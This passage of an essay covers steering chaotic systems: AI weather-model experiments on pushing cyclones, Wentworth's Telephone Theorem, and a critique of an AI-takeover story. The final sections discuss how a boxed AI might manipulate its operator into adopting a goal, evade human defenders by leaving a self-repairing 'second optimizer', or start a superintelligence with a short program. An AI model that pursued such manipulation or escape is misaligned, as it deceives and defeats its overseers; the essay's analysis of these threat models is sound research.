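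Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced the problem to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They used a version of the Lorenz-96 model in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A neural network trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables forecast well, but errors in it grew at about an eighth of the true rate. A network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the fast error growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no fast error growth. The one-hour version showed something like that growth, but its forecasts were useful for only two days.

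Newer models that produce a range of forecasts haven't solved this. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them and found that errors spread to larger scales as they should, but that the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. The evidence for the second finding is uneven, because at a scale of 400 km, three of the four models started with differences already as large as they could become. The differences in the fourth model had room to grow but didn't.

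These failures don't refute the Sandy result, because a warming of 10 or 20 °C is a far larger disturbance than a wingbeat, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that large disturbances grow at similar rates in AI and physics-based models. But the Sandy push may be too large, since *Steering Tropical Cyclones* acknowledges that it may lie outside Aurora's training data. The researchers also changed temperature and humidity without adjusting wind and pressure to match.

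The missing growth matters more for what a planner could achieve with better instruments. According to Selz and Craig, the fast stage dominates only once errors in the starting state fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, an AI model may show fairly well how quickly a plan would go wrong. With smaller errors, it would show each improvement in measurement extending how far ahead a planner can plan, but in the real atmosphere the gains probably shrink as that range approaches a limit of about two weeks.

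### Looking for the largest effect

Pu and colleagues looked for the disturbance that would change a typhoon forecast the most. Their goal was to predict typhoons better, rather than to control them. They wanted to learn which errors in the starting state make the forecast least accurate, so that forecasters can take extra measurements where they would help most.

The search uses FuXi, another AI weather model, and starts with a random disturbance to wind and temperature over the western Pacific and East Asia. The computer runs two five-day forecasts, one with the disturbance and one without, and measures how much they differ in a square around the typhoon's expected position. Because FuXi is a neural network, the computer can work backward through it to find how each part of the disturbance affected this difference. It then alters the disturbance to increase the difference, keeping the disturbance's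 total size within a fixed limit, and repeats the process 200 times.

The energy limit roughly matched the error in forecasters' estimates of the present atmosphere. If all of it went into wind, it would change the wind by an average of about 0.9 metres per second. This was enough to shift the simulated Typhoon Chanthu of 2021 by more than 1,400 km in five days, from a track that curved north to one that ended in southern China. A quarter of that energy shifted it less than 400 km.

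Unlike the Sandy experiment, this one had an independent check. Pu and colleagues put the disturbances found with FuXi into WRF, a physics-based model, and Chanthu again moved by more than 1,400 km. In both models, and across all twelve typhoons, these disturbances changed the forecast more than random ones of the same size did. None of the twelve typhoons was in FuXi's training data. The search also removed features smaller than about 200 km, which kept it away from the small scales where AI models are least reliable.

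The search could alter the air at most heights over about 49 million km², nearly a tenth of the Earth's surface, so a change of 0.9 metres per second is a larger intervention than it sounds beside a warming of 20 °C. The gain depends on imposing the right pattern of changes, which no known technology could do. Even if one could, the disturbance is about as large as the error in the measurements, so a planner could not aim it as a single push.

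The search finds the available push that changes the forecast most, whichever way that sends the typhoon. Chanthu went west because that made the largest difference. The same method could probably aim a storm if it optimized for closeness to a chosen place instead of distance from the forecast. Reaching a chosen place would usually require a different push, and the 1,400 km figure doesn't measure how many places a planner could reach.

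### Pushing toward a stated pressure

In the 2025 study *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Yohei Sawada and colleagues simulated an idealized cyclone in a physics-based model and set out to raise the air pressure at its centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. A higher central pressure means a weaker storm.

As in the control experiments with Lorenz's models, one simulation stood in for nature, and the controller had no access to its true state. The researchers made 101 slightly different versions of the starting humidity, chose one at random as nature, and gave the other 100 to the controller. Every hour, the controller received imperfect readings of wind, temperature, humidity and central pressure, and updated its 100 estimates. It forecast one hour ahead from each, then calculated its changes with the method Sawada had tried on the Lorenz-96 model, entering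 the desired pressure of 960 hectopascals as if it were a future reading.

The controller could only remove water vapour, and only from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the hurricane's centre. It could do this once an hour for 72 hours. The researchers also tried six settings that differed in how strictly they limited the controller to the most promising spots.

The cyclone weakened in every case except the strictest of the six. The controller typically dried the air about 250 km from the centre, upstream of the strongest thunderclouds, which then released less heat. With the more restrictive settings, it acted on less than 1,000 km² at a time, and the weakening took longer to appear. The successful runs all ended at similar pressures, although some removed far more vapour than others could, because the controller intervened less as the storm approached the goal.

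That easing off is a sign of steering that neither the Sandy experiment nor the FuXi search could show, since each involved a single change and no later observations. The goal was also fixed beforehand, and the uncontrolled cyclone was in a stable stage, so it was unlikely to weaken to the same pressure by itself. The controller only partly meets the second test. It coped with noisy readings, but it used the same model as the simulated nature. Sawada and colleagues didn't try a different target pressure, and they left the success rate over many storms for later work.

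The goal was modest, since 5 hectopascals is no larger than the typical error assumed for one reading of the central pressure. The pushes were not tiny, because removing half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air corresponds to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50 percent. The places to treat also kept moving. The study concerns a storm's strength and provides no evidence that a controller could choose its path.

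### One atmosphere and no untouched copy

In all these simulations, researchers could run the same storm again without the push. Someone who seeds a real hurricane sees only one track, and can compare it only with a forecast of what the storm would have done without seeding, so the fourth test, whether the outcome would have been likely without the actor, depends on how good that forecast is.

If someone had made the Sandy push in 2012 and the storm had ended up 323 km from its forecast position, that would be little evidence that the push had moved it. The European model's average error for the twelve typhoons was already larger than that after five days. Similarly, the drop in Esther's energy after seeding is little evidence that the seeding worked, because hurricanes also weaken without it.

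Repeating the push on many storms can separate its effect from forecast error, but the number of storms needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. An average forecast error of 382 km corresponds to a standard deviation of about 305 km in any one direction. If every push moved a storm 323 km the same way, the average shift would reach twice its standard error after about four storms. If every push moved a storm 9.1 km the same way, as with nearly realistic seeding in Aurora, it would take about 4,500 storms. That is more than three centuries of Atlantic storms, at about 14 named storms a year.

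Researchers can trace an intervention's effects on the weather if those effects appear quickly and nearby. In the SNOWIE experiments of 2017, they used radar, airborne instruments and chemical tracers to follow silver iodide from its release to the snow it produced. Nobody could trace the effects of a push to the air over the Caribbean for a week, because those effects would mix with the effects of everything else happening in the atmosphere.

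Huang and colleagues therefore propose comparing large sets of simulations with and without the intervention. This can show that the intervention made an outcome more likely, provided the model responds to it as the atmosphere would. The results would matter in court, because a storm that misses one country may strike another, and Huang and colleagues list liability across borders among the unsolved problems. If the model gets the response wrong, a court relying on it could blame the people who intervened for a landfall that would have happened anyway, or clear them of one they caused.

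## Reaching a distant goal through other people

Someone planning a party three weeks ahead can't know whether it will rain, because weather that far off is beyond the prediction horizon. But they can be fairly sure that about a dozen friends will be in their living room at seven o'clock on the chosen Saturday, even though they can predict hardly any of the traffic, illness and changing moods before then. Wentworth used a party like this to illustrate optimization at a distance.

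Suppose the host writes to 12 friends with a date, a time and an address. With 30 possible days, 12 possible hours and 100,000 homes in the city, the message picks one of 36 million combinations, which takes about 25 bits. Most other facts about the day the host writes soon stop helping to predict where the friends will be on that Saturday. The 25 bits still predict it three weeks later, because each friend has the details in a calendar.

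### What survives a long chain

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, from *Information at a distance is mediated by deterministic constraints*, explains why distant things share so little information. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ what the nth player hears. Each player hears only the previous one, so the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ never rises as n grows. It can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough down the line, each step loses almost no information, and whatever remains must be of a kind that later steps pass on almost intact.

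A small error at each step eventually destroys a message passed from person to person. Suppose the message is a single "yes" or "no" and each listener mishears it 5 percent of the time. The first listener is right 95 percent of the time, the twentieth 56 percent, and the fortieth 51 percent, barely better than a guess.

*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives the exact condition for a step that loses nothing. The message before the step and the message after it must always justify the same beliefs about the original:

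P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁).

Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint because some feature of the message must pass through the step unchanged every time. In a closed box of gas, energy, volume and the number of molecules meet this condition, much as total energy does on a billiard table.

The theorem describes a limit but not how quickly it is approached. One reader suggested that asking how far information travels would be more useful than asking whether it travels forever. That is true for a party, where information about the date has to survive for only three weeks.

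Information can also survive noisy steps if there are enough copies. Wentworth imagines cutting two new pieces of string to match an old one, throwing the old one away, and repeating this with every new piece. Each cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ pieces, and the error in their average length is

σ√(1 − 1/2ⁿ),

which never exceeds σ. With a single piece copied over and over, the error would grow to σ√n, more than six times σ after 40 rounds. Repetition helps the whisperers in the same way. If each player hears every whisper five times, with independent errors, and believes the majority, the fortieth player is right about 96 percent of the time.

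Besides keeping copies of the message, the guests notice errors and work around obstacles. If the host writes "Saturday the 18th" and the 18th is a Friday, somebody will ask which day is right. A guest who finds a road closed takes another, although the host never chose anyone's route. Each guest is a sighted controller, so the host doesn't have to forecast the journeys.

The host passes all four tests of steering. They chose the evening in advance, the guests arrive despite closed roads, and an invitation for Sunday would have brought them on Sunday instead. Without an invitation, the 12 friends would almost certainly not have met there at that hour.

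### Many small actions, one evening

Wentworth's picture of a phased array, in which many weak antennas act in time with one another, applies to the host's own actions. If waves from 100 antennas arrive in step, the combined wave at the target is 100 times as strong as one antenna's. Power is proportional to the square of the wave's strength, so it is 10,000 times as great. With random timing, the power is only about 100 times as great on average. Similarly, inviting people, ordering food and borrowing chairs produce a party only if they are all for the same Saturday. However, a radio wave has nobody along its path to correct it, so the picture leaves out how guests can correct the plan.

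The objection that any distant goal is equivalent to a goal for one's own actions relies on dynamic programming, which works backward from the goal one step at a time. The host assigns a value to every possible Saturday evening. Each possible Friday then gets the average value of the evenings it could lead to, each Thursday gets the average of its possible Fridays, and so on back to the day of writing, until every possible message has a score. One could then say that the host is only trying to write a high-scoring message.

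Wentworth replied that the equivalence need not hold in reverse. Someone who had discussed the problem with him recalled the reason as being that there are more ways to optimize what is nearby. Suppose the host can choose among 30 dates and 1,000 wordings, and the wording has no effect on the party. Any goal for the party then gives all 1,000 wordings of the same date the same score, so 30 numbers describe it completely, one for each date. A goal for messages in general needs 30,000 numbers, one for each combination of date and wording. For example, a host who cares only about using an elegant typeface has a goal for messages that matches no goal for the party.

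Under the Telephone Theorem, the gap widens with distance because fewer differences between actions still matter at the far end. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth said that people can affect things far away only through whatever survives the distance.

### One remark and a chain of accidents

Some people who worry about advanced AI tell a story that involves a chain at least as long, with nothing to preserve the message. An AI confined to a box says something to its operator. The operator then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, and a sequence of events that no human could follow ends with nanofactories that kill everyone. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts, criticizes this story. Heninger and Johnson knew it only from conversation,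 and they acknowledged that few people's views about AI depend on it.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, object that somewhere along the chain, the plan will depend on something chaotic, whose state the AI would have to know more exactly than anyone can measure it. They allow the AI unlimited cognitive ability within the laws of physics, but more thinking can't replace a measurement that nobody has made.

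Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out an example. A ball bounces without friction among three round disks of radius R, each separated from the others by a gap L. If the line of the ball's path passes a distance b from a disk's centre, the ball strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path, a small distance db to one side, strikes at an angle that differs by db/(R cos θ). The bounce doubles this difference in direction. By the time the balls have crossed the gap, the distance between them is at least

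2L db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to turn a direct hit on a disk into a miss. A camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces. Locating it to the width of an atom, which is a million times more precise, would extend the forecast by fewer than nine bounces.

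Heninger's claim that quantum mechanics rules out anything better than atomic precision is wrong for an object as heavy as a pinball. The quantum limit for an 80-gram steel ball is far smaller than an atom, and by the same calculation it would allow roughly 22 bounces. Heat and vibration would probably ruin the forecast well before that, and a limit of 22 bounces supports the argument as well as 12 does.

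People may be harder to predict than pinballs. AI Impacts estimates that errors in predicting chaotic networks of neurons grow about 2.7-fold in less than a second. Even if this took a full second, a forecast an hour ahead would require knowing the starting state to about 5,200 binary digits. The best atomic clocks, among the most precise instruments ever built, are accurate to about 60 binary digits.

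But this calculation applies only to behaviour that depends on the chaotic activity. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the claim that all human behaviour is unpredictable in the long run "clearly false", since people can predict some of it far in advance. People can often predict whether a friend will be at a party on Saturday, but probably not exactly how a tone of voice will affect a stranger's next conversation. Nobody writes the tone down or asks the speaker to confirm it.

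### Planning around the chaos

In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader replied that chaotic systems are "steerable", because someone who knows the state and the rules can direct them with an arbitrarily weak push. Another answered that nobody can control more than they can predict. The doubling rule supports the first reader, but only if the actor can measure the starting number extremely precisely and nothing disturbs it afterwards. The second reader's rule is too strict. A thermostat controls a room's temperature for years without a weather forecast, and the controller of the logistic map uses predictions no more than one step ahead.

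Heninger points out that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that brings it back to the flippers, so it spends little time among the bumpers. Heninger still concludes that anyone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Readers of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected strongly, and one quoted the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. The readers are right on this point. The limit of 12 bounces doesn't determine how long a good player can keep a ball in play, because the player needs to predict only one shot at a time.

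The same discussion raised the more general point that speed, foresight and force can partly replace one another. Fast controllers confine the turbulent plasma in a fusion reactor without predicting it far ahead, because they correct each disturbance while it is still small. AI Impacts says that people can similarly gain partial control of the weather by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day. The evidence for deliberate control of real storms is weak, but daily correction did work in the simulated atmospheres of Miyoshi and Sun and others. The AI in the story speaks only once, so it can't make later corrections, but an AI that talks to its operator every day could keep correcting its plan.

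A planner can also change the system to stop it behaving chaotically. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum (two rods joined end to end), which can be made to stand upright by rapid vibration. For an ordinary pendulum 20 cm long, moving the pivot up and down by 1 cm either way about 32 times a second is enough. This requires no measurement, but it does require continual force, which a single remark doesn't supply.

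The remaining option is to choose a goal that doesn't depend on detail. In *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, Wentworth considers a rule that turns a million yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. If the rule is picked at random from all possible rules, a person who knows all but 50 of the inputs can do almost no better than guess the output, because the unknown inputs leave about 10¹⁵ possibilities and very nearly half of them give "yes". Majority voting is a rare exception. If a million people vote by tossing coins, 999,950 of the votes are enough to settle the result about 96 percent of the time.

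A sensible host chooses a goal that requires only a certain number of the guests to come, rather than all of them. Suppose there are 12 guests, and each has an 85 percent chance of coming, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 come is only 14 percent, but the chance that at least eight come is 98 percent.

*Chaos alone is no bar* also objects that if chaos made plans impossible for a superintelligence, it would make them impossible for people too, yet people regularly plan successfully. This is a good answer to the claim that chaos rules out long plans in general, but it doesn't show that the single remark in the story would work. Human plans succeed because people use calendars, make repeated corrections and choose goals that can be met even if some guests are absent. A planner who did the same would not be following the plan in the story.

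### When others correct against the plan

People who correct errors can also defeat a plan. If a rival tells a guest that the party is off, the guest can ask the host and correct the error within minutes. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader argued that people with faster feedback can cancel an intervention even if they are much less intelligent than the planner, unless the planner can disable them first. People can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a guard rolls a die each night to choose one of six patrol routes, a plan that depends on guessing the route five nights in a row has a 1 in 7,776 chance of success.

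This defence works only if the people affected notice the intervention, want to stop it and act before it is too late. A slow change that nobody monitors may meet no resistance. Chaos also limits the defenders' forecasts as much as the planner's, and as a reader of the pinball essay pointed out, an AI only needs to outperform humans, not overcome the limits set by physics.

The reader who described the defence also said the planner could get around it by leaving behind what is in effect a second optimizer, something that repairs itself and keeps correcting toward the goal after the planner has lost contact.

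### A few lines of code

One reader of Wentworth's proof that bits of optimization can't grow along a chain proposed an extreme case of this. Someone sends a few lines of code to a distant server, which starts a superintelligence that reshapes the whole world. If the code is 200 characters long and each character is one of 64, the sender has performed 1,200 bits of optimization compared with random typing. By the proof, the number can't be higher at any later stage, however much of the world changes. The reader thought this a fairly small amount. The reply was that that many bits don't let the sender choose what the superintelligence will aim for, which would take more.

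Suppose the sender knows only one working program, which covers the Earth with trees. A sender who wants deserts can't use it. The sender can only choose whether to send it, which is one bit of choice at most. If the program also contains a line where the sender can specify any of 16 goals, that line adds four bits. Wentworth's other measure is how much the outcome reveals about an actor's goal when the goal is assigned at random. By that measure, the 1,200 bits used to make the program run add nothing by themselves.

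Specifying a goal may take far more than one line. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth imagined someone asking an AI how to make a material with unusual properties. That person also doesn't want the AI to cover the whole Earth in solar panels to power the process, but probably wouldn't think to say so. Wentworth believed the list of such unstated wishes is endless. A sender who leaves them out may determine which material gets made but not what else happens.

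Once the program is running, the superintelligence does the day-to-day steering. It measures the world, corrects errors and would carry on if the sender disappeared. The sender has also steered the outcome if they could have chosen a different world by changing a line of code. Both can steer the same outcome, as at the party, where the host chose the evening and the guests found their own way there. But a sender who couldn't choose the goal caused the outcome without steering it, like the person who dropped a match in a dry wood. And if someone else was about to send the same code an hour later, the first sender made little difference to the outcome.

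The single remark could work similarly if it persuaded the operator to adopt a goal. The operator would then remember the goal, notice setbacks and work around them, so the AI wouldn't need to forecast anyone's tone of voice. Chaos doesn't rule this out. Success would depend on whether the operator could be persuaded, and on whether other people noticed and intervened.

AI Impacts thinks chaos makes persuasion harder too, because an AI can't simulate a particular person's brain accurately and test thousands of remarks on the copy. One reader answered that many people are already skilled manipulators without simulating brains. Another found some comfort in the possibility that an AI might have to keep renewing its influence, in which case a stay in the countryside could be enough to clear someone's mind. AI Impacts suggested checking how well the most capable human brainwashers do, but had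 not yet done so in 2023.
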